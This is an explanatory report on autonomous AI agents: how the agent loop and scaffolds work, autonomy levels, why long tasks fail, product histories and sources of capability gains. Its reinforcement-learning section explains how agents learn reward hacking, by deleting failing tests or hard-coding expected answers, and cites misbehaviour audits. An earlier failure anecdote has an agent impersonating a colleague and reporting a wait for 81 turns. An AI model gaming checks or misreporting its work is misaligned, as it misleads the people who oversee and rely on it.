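# Autonomous digital agents: where progress comes from, who makes it, and when key abilities are expected

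## What is an autonomous digital agent, and when is one finished?

An autonomous digital agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on a computer over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person directing each one. A user might ask it to fix a bug in a program, fill in a set of web forms or gather figures for a report. The agent decides where to start, acts, and uses the result to choose its next action. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent can edit the file or submit the form itself.

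The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading developers emphasise different things. OpenAI emphasises the outcome, defining an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasises control, defining it as a system in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) uses "workflow" rather than "agent" for a program that calls a language model at fixed points along a path a programmer set in advance.

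Counting agents requires a stricter definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only products that could take at least three actions unaided, make changes on a computer, handle loosely worded instructions and work with a moderate degree of independence. These criteria are easy to meet, and the products that meet them range from chat assistants that can click through a website to office software that starts running whenever an email arrives.

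### One run, from goal to stop

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a small repair job from start to finish. A programmer has a file of code and a set of tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. Some of the tests fail, and the programmer asks the agent in one sentence to fix them.

Software around the model adds standing instructions and a list of available tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command) to that sentence, then sends the whole text to the model. The model requests a test run. The software runs the tests and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model requests two files, the code and its tests, and receives their contents. Next it requests a change to the code and another test run, and this time all three pass. In the fourth round the model returns only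 text, reporting that it has fixed the bug, and the run ends.

Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. Each request depended on the result before it, and a different fault would have led to different files and perhaps dozens more rounds. Every round works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the model in OpenAI's coding agent replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the software run a tool. After a tool call, the software adds the result to the end of the text and queries the model again with the longer version.

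So the text keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the text nears that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The summary can leave out instructions from early in the run, a problem that short jobs don't have.

The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, whether or not the job is done. In the example, the passing tests support the model's report, but only because the model happened to run them again. The user can also limit the number of rounds or the amount spent. A cap of two rounds would have stopped this run before the model changed any code.

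### The model and the scaffold

The decisions in that run came from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind that also powers chatbots. Everything else came from the scaffold, which many developers call the harness. This is the software that runs the loop, supplies tools and memory, and feeds results back to the model. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

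Small changes to a scaffold can matter a good deal. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for a software benchmark, they spent more time on the tools than on the instructions. The model kept getting file locations wrong after it had moved to another folder, so the engineers changed the tool to accept only full file addresses, and the mistakes stopped. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, although past some point adding to the scaffold makes results worse. The survey found no controlled comparison that settles how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. A test score therefore measures the two together, and a new score may reflect a change in either.

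Developers improve the model itself partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This works best on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can score quickly and automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests. Checks also help an agent during a run. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to make checks as quantitative as possible so that the agent can verify more of its own work. An agent writing a strategy memo has no such checks and gets much less feedback from its surroundings.

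### How much the user stays involved

Agents also differ in how much they leave to the person who set the goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates them all with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | The user's role | How the research job goes |
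|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan, divide the work and proceed in parallel. The user can take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views and preferences along the way. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent returns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential step. |
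| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a complete report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch. |

The model and tools are identical in all five rows. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy, and a weak one that runs sums in the background all day has high autonomy. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, one keyboard shortcut switches Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between asking before each edit and command and making edits without asking. Reaching L5 is therefore not a milestone in itself. To connect the two scales, Feng and colleagues propose starting an agent on a task with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a set success rate. The level at which it does so gives some indication of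 its ability.

### Why long tasks are hard

An agent given a whole job must get through many steps, any of which can fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no error is ever corrected, a task of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *N*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% the odds of success drop below even at 69 steps. At 99.9%, they drop below even at 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times longer, so gains per step that look modest can greatly increase the length of task an agent finishes.

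The calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. But in the repair job above, if the first edit had been wrong, a test would have failed and the model could have tried again.

Wang and colleagues use a small model with illustrative numbers to show how much repair helps. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and while an error remains, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. Without repair, the agent completes 100 steps without such a failure about one time in ten. If it has a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing a remaining error, that rises to about six in ten, and most of those runs end free of errors. An agent that errs on 3% of steps and repairs its mistakes therefore does better than one that errs on 1% and repairs nothing. With repair, success still declines with length because some errors cause irreversible failure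 before the agent catches them, but by less than half a percent per step.

Real agents may not act on evidence of their own errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

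The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, before the current models. Other evidence also suggests that one error tends to lead to more. In the long runs behind *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Across ten models in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22% of long tasks, where the simple calculation predicted 33%. The three strongest models still scored at least 79% on the longest tasks, above the 76% average for all ten on the shortest.

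The sum can thus be too high or too low, and Chen and colleagues suggest treating it as a baseline to compare results against. They often see most long runs go well and a few derail completely, for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict.

An agent also can't repair every mistake. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it so the user can undo an edit, but it can't take back a change to a remote database or a message already sent. Trying again can also do harm, such as paying a bill twice. In UndoBench, a 2026 test that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation repeated the outside action in 53% of trials.

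### Three things people mean by "finished"

An agent that can do a job in a laboratory needs more work before a company can rely on it. Research finds a method that works. Development turns the method into a dependable product, with a scaffold, permissions, limits and a way to recover from errors. Deployment gives the product to people who use it for their own work. The stages overlap, since users find faults that developers then have to fix, but they can also be years apart. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both date from 2022 and gained their agent features only later.

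People call an agent "finished" at very different points in its development. The earliest is when it has been *shown once on a test*, meaning that it completes a relevant kind of task, under set conditions, at a stated success rate. That rate is often 50%, as in the time horizon, which is the length of the longest task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Passing a test can also overstate an agent's ability. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which nearly 30% of software fixes that passed their tests behaved differently from the human-written fix, and another which found that a well-known agent benchmark counted empty responses as successes.

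*Reliable in real work* is a much higher standard. The agent must succeed nearly every time on jobs with vague instructions and missing information, including when it is given the same job again. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance of getting five such jobs right in a row. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on who checks the work.

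*Widely used* means that many people or organisations routinely give the agent this kind of job. Price, trust, habit and law affect how widely an agent is used, as well as its ability. An agent can be widely used before it is reliable. If checking a result takes far less time than producing it, an agent that often fails can still be worth using, with a person reviewing everything it does.

These differences can move a date by years. Someone might have forecast some years ago that agents would fix software bugs by 2027. In December 2024 Anthropic reported that its agents could already solve real problems from GitHub, the code-sharing site, in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The same article warned that human review remained crucial, because tests could not show whether a fix suited the wider system. The forecast could be said to have come true more than two years early if it meant a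 test result, but not if it meant dependable work without a reviewer. Two forecasters can therefore give dates far apart and still agree entirely about the technology. A forecast is worth checking only if it states the kind of task, the success rate and how much a person still checks the work. If it concerns use, it must also state how many people will be using the agent.

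## How long did earlier breakthroughs take to become working products?

The wait between a first demonstration and a product that people used for their own work has ranged from one year for coding agents to fifteen years for driverless cars. Each gap below runs from when a system first did the relevant kind of job in a test or contest to when a developer released a product that ordinary users used for their own work, even if they still had to check the results. Other reasonable start and end dates would change some of the gaps by years, and the gap for web agents by decades.

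### Websites and desktops

In the autumn of 1991 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, began a project to build "softbots", or software robots. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described one that used the commands and databases of the early internet. A user filled in a form with a request, such as sending the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The software translated the form into a logical formula, and a planning program searched for a sequence of actions that would make the formula true. If one approach failed, the softbot tried another. The planner used a library that listed what each tool required and what it produced. One tool found e-mail addresses but required the person's workplace. To find the address of a researcher named David McAllester, the softbot would first search publication databases for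 a report that gave his institution.

Much of this resembles the loop that runs agents today, but Etzioni and Weld had to describe every tool by hand, and the softbot could not use a tool without a description. They had also not yet implemented their rules against harmful side effects, so a softbot told to bring a disk below 90% full might delete irreplaceable files.

Etzioni and Weld later co-founded Netbot, which had a product within three years of their 1994 paper. The University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997) announced a test version of Jango, a program that searched the web for a product, listed vendors, prices and reviews, and could start an order. Jango only handled shopping, and the general assistant described in the 1994 paper took another thirty years.

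Learning replaced the hand-written library in 2017, when Shi, Karpathy and colleagues trained agents to operate web pages by imitating people and by reinforcement learning (*World of Bits*). The agents completed a range of tasks but remained far behind humans. They started almost from scratch, with no general knowledge of language or of what a web page is for. WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, started from GPT-3, which had already learned from a large body of text. It searched the web through a text-only browser, followed links and collected quotations to support its answers. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who demonstrated the task 56% of the time. But WebGPT could only read, so it couldn't fill in a form or change a file.

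*OSWorld* (2024) introduced a shared benchmark of 369 complete tasks on real operating systems, scored by scripts that inspected the computer afterwards. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from screenshots and returned clicks and keystrokes. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* lists that model at 22%. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025 and ChatGPT agent that July.

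Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, traced the project directly to 2017, eight years before its release, and its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* gives the team's account of what had changed since then. The team now started from a foundation model, which had to be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning could begin. The team then ran the model on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and graded only the final result, so people didn't need to record every click. Chu guessed that the computing power for training had grown something like 100,000-fold. OpenAI still advised against using the agent for critical tasks.

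The scores then rose quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists results that OSWorld's team checked on a revised version of the test. In July 2025 OpenAI's computer-use model scored 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63% in October, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 72% in March 2026, about the human rate on the original test. Claude Fable 5 scored 86% in August. The firm Intelligence Indeed got the best result, 90.2%, with a scaffold that also lets the model act by writing code.

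These tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 computer tasks into about 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to score each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, against 83.4% on OSWorld, which suggests that some runs reach the right end state by a faulty route. Scores fell further on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts while new emails change the details. In June the best agent finished 20.6% of them. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5 was at 44% on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

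Higher figures for the same test usually measure something else. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page explains that a job counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, about 27 on average, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that fills in an entire claim but enters the wrong total gets most of the partial credit, even though the claim is wrong. On the autumn leaderboard, Opus 5 completes 44% of jobs and has a partial score of 78%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives 89.3% for its newest model, but that is a partial score on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, and excludes tasks that need internet access. Scores also depend on the version. The same page gives GPT-6 Astra 79.5%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 72.6% on the corresponding part of version 2.0. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* compilation warns that even the June and August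 releases of 2.0 differ in tasks and grading.

### Coding agents

Coding began with a better test, *SWE-bench* (2023), which collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The projects' own programmers had already solved each problem and had added or changed tests as part of the work. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's builders checked that these tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. A model receives the old code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its change makes the tests pass, so nobody has to read the answer. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

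In spring 2024 a team at Princeton released SWE-agent, which *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes as an agent working inside an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands and displays designed for a language model instead of a person. The interface showed a file about a hundred lines at a time, for example, and rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. Using GPT-4, SWE-agent solved about 12.5% of the problems. The best earlier system, which could not run anything and try again, solved 3.8%.

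Products followed within a year. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. All three run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so they could use a programmer's existing tests and tools. The model behind the first Claude Code solved about 62% of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench. *SWE-Factory* (2025) explains that people had checked by hand that these problems were clear and solvable. Coding agents reached the public with about twice the success rate of OpenAI's computer-use model, on tasks whose results were also easier to check.

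In December 2025 the leading model on SWE-bench Verified scored 80.9%, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Digital Applied (2026) reported a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, which leaves 25 problems unsolved. The 2% score from 2023 was on the full SWE-bench set and the 95% was on the cleaned Verified set, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would remove most of the rise. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, according to CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review*.

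Anthropic's November table for Fable 5.2 includes neither test. It lists newer ones such as FrontierCode 2.0, on which the model scores 49.1%. The best result Snorkel AI shows for SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files, is 16.6%. Developers replace a test once models have nearly solved it, so a low score on a new test is weak evidence that coding agents have stalled.

Researchers also use such problems for training. *SWE-Factory* lists two collections built for that purpose. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks, and SWE-smith has more than 50,000, generated automatically from 128 code projects.

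### Finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. Entrants had to build systems that found, exploited and repaired software flaws with no human help. Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon, won with its system Mayhem. Mayhem then competed against human teams at the same event and came last.

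The small, simplified test environment of DARPA's 2016 contest limited what the result could show. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes a system from DARPA's later contest, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept that used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture. ForAllSecure went on to sell Mayhem as a software testing tool, but automatic repair of the large, ordinary programs that hospitals and power companies run was still out of reach.

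DARPA took this on in its AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. Entrants could now use large language models, which read ordinary source code. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, most of which were already in a free public testing service. The finalists had three practice rounds, then one scored round in an isolated environment.

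DARPA reported in August 2025 that the finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA required finalists to publish their systems as open source and offered support for turning them into products, so the contest itself helped move the research towards use. In September 2026 OpenAI offered secure code review and patching as ordinary uses of GPT-6 Astra.

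The first systems were published nine years after the 2016 final. DARPA had the same problem in mind throughout, but once language models were available, the work took two years, counting from the start of the second contest.

### AutoGPT

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. As *On AutoGPT* explains, GPT-4 generated a list of tasks from the user's goal, put them in order and carried them out. Plug-ins let it browse the web, and a store outside the model kept track of the work. Xiao (2023) reports in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* that 44,000 GitHub users marked the project with a star in seven days, but judges it unsuitable for real-world use.

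Users soon discovered why. Thought Eddies' *Auto-GPT* describes a run in which the program, given an investment goal, searched for market news, looked up the best-performing stocks and downloaded an article from Forbes. It then repeatedly tried to download the same article, even after the user suggested something else to look for. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* reports that some other developers' runs also looped for long periods without a result. Teaching notes from VIPS, an engineering school, attribute the failures to the program's lack of real planning, memory consolidation and error recovery, and to GPT-4 itself, which lost track of what it was doing over long runs. An investment plan, like a strategy memo, also has no tests that the program could run to check its work.

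Nobody maintains the original AutoGPT script any more. Richards's company has replaced it with a more tightly managed product under the same name, and IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* still describes the tool as experimental. AutoGPT failed as a product, but its central idea succeeded commercially elsewhere. Claude Code, which appeared less than two years after AutoGPT, runs on the same kind of loop, with a stronger model, better tools and, in most of its work, tests to run.

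### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an example of a technology whose mistakes can kill. DARPA held its first desert race for them in March 2004, and none of the 15 vehicles that started got much farther than seven miles along a course of about 140 miles. Nineteen months later, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car won in just under seven hours.

A driverless taxi service open to the public took fifteen more years. Google started its own project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. The desert course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and the organisers gave the teams the route in advance. Even the paid service covered only a limited area that Waymo had mapped in detail, a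 compromise similar to the one Netbot had made with Jango.

Checking that a car is safe takes a long time because road deaths are rare. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had the same death rate and drove *n* hundred million miles, the probability of no deaths would be e^(−1.2*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 2.5. A company would therefore need some 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than the average driver. Developers also use crashes and near misses as earlier signals, but these are still events on real roads. By contrast, a programmer can test a code change in minutes and can usually restore the old version if the test misses something.

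### What shortened the gap

| Case | First demonstration | What was missing | What supplied it | First product in ordinary use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and desktops | World of Bits, 2017 | General knowledge of language and web pages | Foundation models, then training on graded tasks | Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 8 years (about 30 from the softbots) |
| Coding | SWE-agent, 2024 | A stronger model | Newer models that could use a programmer's own tools and tests | Claude Code and Codex CLI, 2025 | About 1 year |
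| Finding and repairing flaws | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Ability to handle real software | Language models that read source code | Open-source systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | 9 years |
| AutoGPT | The program itself, 2023 | A steadier model, error recovery and a check on results | Later models, in other companies' products | None from the original program | No product after more than 3 years |
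| Driverless cars | Desert race, 2005 | Handling of traffic and rare events, and evidence of safety | Years of supervised driving in mapped areas | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | 15 years |

Easy automatic checks alone don't explain how quickly coding agents became products, because two of the slow cases had them too. A computer could score the tasks in World of Bits, and machines refereed the 2016 contest, yet both took most of a decade to lead to working products. Checks help most once a model succeeds often enough for training to build on its successes, which is what the ChatGPT agent team meant by requiring basic competence first.

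The model thus seems to have been the main obstacle for software agents, so the long gaps in the table are less independent than they look. Work on coding, desktops and software flaws began in different years, with different methods and sponsors, yet all three produced something usable in 2025. The gaps of eight and nine years largely reflect how long before foundation models the early demonstrations came. They are a poor guide to how long the next ability will take, since foundation models now exist.

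Low risk from errors has mattered most when products are released. Programmers work with saved versions and habitually review each other's changes, so a coding agent that was often wrong could still be useful in 2025. Desktop agents have less of this protection because they send emails, submit forms and move money, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with a warning. Self-driving cars have almost no such protection. This suggests that waits should be shortest for digital work that a computer can check and a user can undo, and longer for jobs such as negotiating a contract or managing a patient's care, even if the underlying model handles them well in a demonstration.

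Five cases can't establish any of this firmly. Three explanations will fit almost any five histories, and all three conditions held at once in coding, so that case can't separate their effects. Money may also have played a part, since AI companies employ many programmers and sell to many more, which gave them reason to fix coding agents first.

### The demonstrations that came to nothing

Four of the five cases in the table ended in a product, which is partly why people remember them. Most demonstrations never become products, and nobody writes their history. Suppose ten demonstrations lead to two products, each after two years. Someone who looks only at the products will conclude that a breakthrough takes two years to reach users, even though four out of five demonstrations never do.

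Some of the failures in driverless cars are known because the companies were large enough to make news when they stopped. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after one of the cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. All of them had vehicles that drove themselves on public roads. The fifteen-year gap between breakthrough and product is based on Waymo alone and leaves out these companies, which stopped before they had a lasting product.

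The opposite mistake is to call something a failure too soon. In 2015, an observer could reasonably have listed softbots and driverless taxis among the ideas that never worked. Statisticians would call such cases censored, meaning that the wait has lasted at least a known number of years and may still end. AutoGPT's entry in the table is censored in this sense. Averaging only the completed gaps leaves these cases out, which biases the average towards short waits.

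This severely distorts estimates of whether a particular company or program will succeed. AutoGPT's 44,000 stars in a week show that popularity can be poor evidence of success. The distortion is milder for estimates of whether anyone will turn a demonstrated ability into a product, since the methods of failed projects often survive in a rival's product, as AutoGPT's loop did. Most forecasts about agents are of this second kind, but the evidence for them is often a single company's demonstration.

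## Where have the gains come from?

Agents have improved through larger pretraining runs, better training methods, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, more computation while answering, better scaffolds and, most recently, teams of agents. Nobody has worked out how much each source contributed, and an exact division probably doesn't exist, because the sources increase one another's effects. A better pretrained model succeeds more often on practice tasks, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from, and a model trained to reason at length benefits more from extra computing time. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one source changed while the others stayed roughly constant.

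### Larger pretraining runs

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous collection of text and code. Developers track progress with the *loss*, the average of −log *p* over text they kept out of training, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

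OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves at the end of 2026, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives both sets of figures. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the right next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. Although the difference looks small, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems began once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

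For years the main way to lower a model's loss was to use far more computing power. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025 by using less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, although the earlier trend would have called for about 10^27 arithmetic operations. A run that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into ability.

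OpenAI's curve fits this account. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come after pretraining. In 2026 the loss fell steeply again, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Anthropic's curve has a similar shape on a different scale. It stayed at 0.279 for three Claude Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, but the similar drop at Anthropic makes that less likely.

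GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much a larger pretraining run helps by itself. Its loss was 0.876. It scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ten points above GPT-4o.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means using better methods to get a more capable model from the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI also counts better data, so it calls the term a bit of a misnomer. By this broader definition, some of the gains from reinforcement learning are algorithmic too.

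Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given the strongest statement from inside a laboratory, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on trend. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as the final run. The article argues against using pretraining loss to set limits on AI development, so Kaplan had a reason to stress what loss misses, though few people are better placed to know where the gains came from.

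The best-known outside estimate is about sixfold a year, and its derivation is short enough to follow. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first gave each model a single capability score, *C*, fitted to its results on about 40 benchmarks. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much capability a given increase in computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three families of its LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability one year later can therefore reduce log *F* by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is close to 6.

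By the same numbers, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for roughly 0.3 of that, slightly more than half. The remaining 0.25 would correspond to training runs growing about four-and-a-half-fold a year. Slightly over half is less than "dominated" suggests, but the data of Ho and colleagues end in November 2025, before any of the models that Kaplan had in mind for 2026.

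The estimate is also very uncertain. The oldest LLaMA family gives a fivefold gain a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Estimates also vary with what is measured. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the cost of matching an existing ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. An older estimate, for pretraining alone, is about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

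A deeper difficulty is that many methods help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Compared with the design it replaced, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 6 for training runs of 10^15 operations and about 28 at 10^17. The saving extrapolates to a factor of about 91 at the scale researchers used when they introduced it in 2017. Most of that gain would not have appeared without growth in computing power, so it came from both that growth and the better method. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, and they say they lack the data to test this.

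### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. For an agent learning to repair software, a training step might go as follows, though laboratories differ in the details.

The developer first packages a task as a training environment, a sealed virtual computer that software can reset to the same starting state as often as needed. For a bug-fixing task, it holds a code project with a known bug, a written request, the tools an agent would have, and a set of tests to score the agent's work.

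The model then attempts the task several times, say eight, using the ordinary agent loop. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one, it opens the right file at once, while in another it spends thirty rounds on the wrong one. When an attempt ends, the scorer runs the tests and gives the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts pass.

The update compares each attempt with the group's average of 0.25. A passing attempt stands 0.75 above it and a failing one 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that everything the model wrote in the passing attempts becomes slightly more probable in the same circumstances, and everything it wrote in the failing ones slightly less so:

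change in parameters ∝ Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) ∇ log π(attempt *i*),

where *R*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, *R̄* is the average, and π is the probability the model gave to its own output in that attempt. The text that the tools sent back doesn't count, because the model didn't write it. The process then moves to another task, and repeats this over a very large number of tasks.

The formula has two limits. First, if all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups, which is why the ChatGPT agent team needed a model with basic competence first. Second, each attempt gets a single score, so if a successful run of 200 actions includes fifty pointless ones, the update reinforces those too. Only averaging over many attempts removes them, which means each improvement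 on long tasks takes a great deal of computation.

The scorer also has no access to what the developer meant. Suppose the agent can edit the test folder, and one attempt in a hundred deletes the failing test and scores 1. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time, the group average is about 0.11. The shortcut beats that average by 0.89 every time it occurs, while an honest attempt on average falls slightly short. The updates will therefore make the shortcut common, even if it is rare at first and the model isn't aiming to cheat. Developers can put the tests out of reach, but an agent may still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

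Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. According to 凤凰网's summary of Kaplan's article, intensive training can turn a flaw in even one scorer into a general habit of score-seeking, and faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour. Kaplan also compared four models that had the same later training. In automated audits, the largest, Fable 5.2, had a misbehaviour score of 2.67, compared with 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5. Stronger pretraining may therefore make this kind of damage less likely, though Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

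Academics have built some environments, such as the SWE-smith collection. The large laboratories make their own and buy others. TechCrunch described a growing market in September 2025, with start-ups such as Mechanize and Prime Intellect competing against established data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor. It also cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This was only a plan, and little is publicly known about actual spending. Costs must vary widely, because existing software comes with tests, whereas a simulated accounts department needs somebody to build the software, invent the records and decide what counts as a correct answer.

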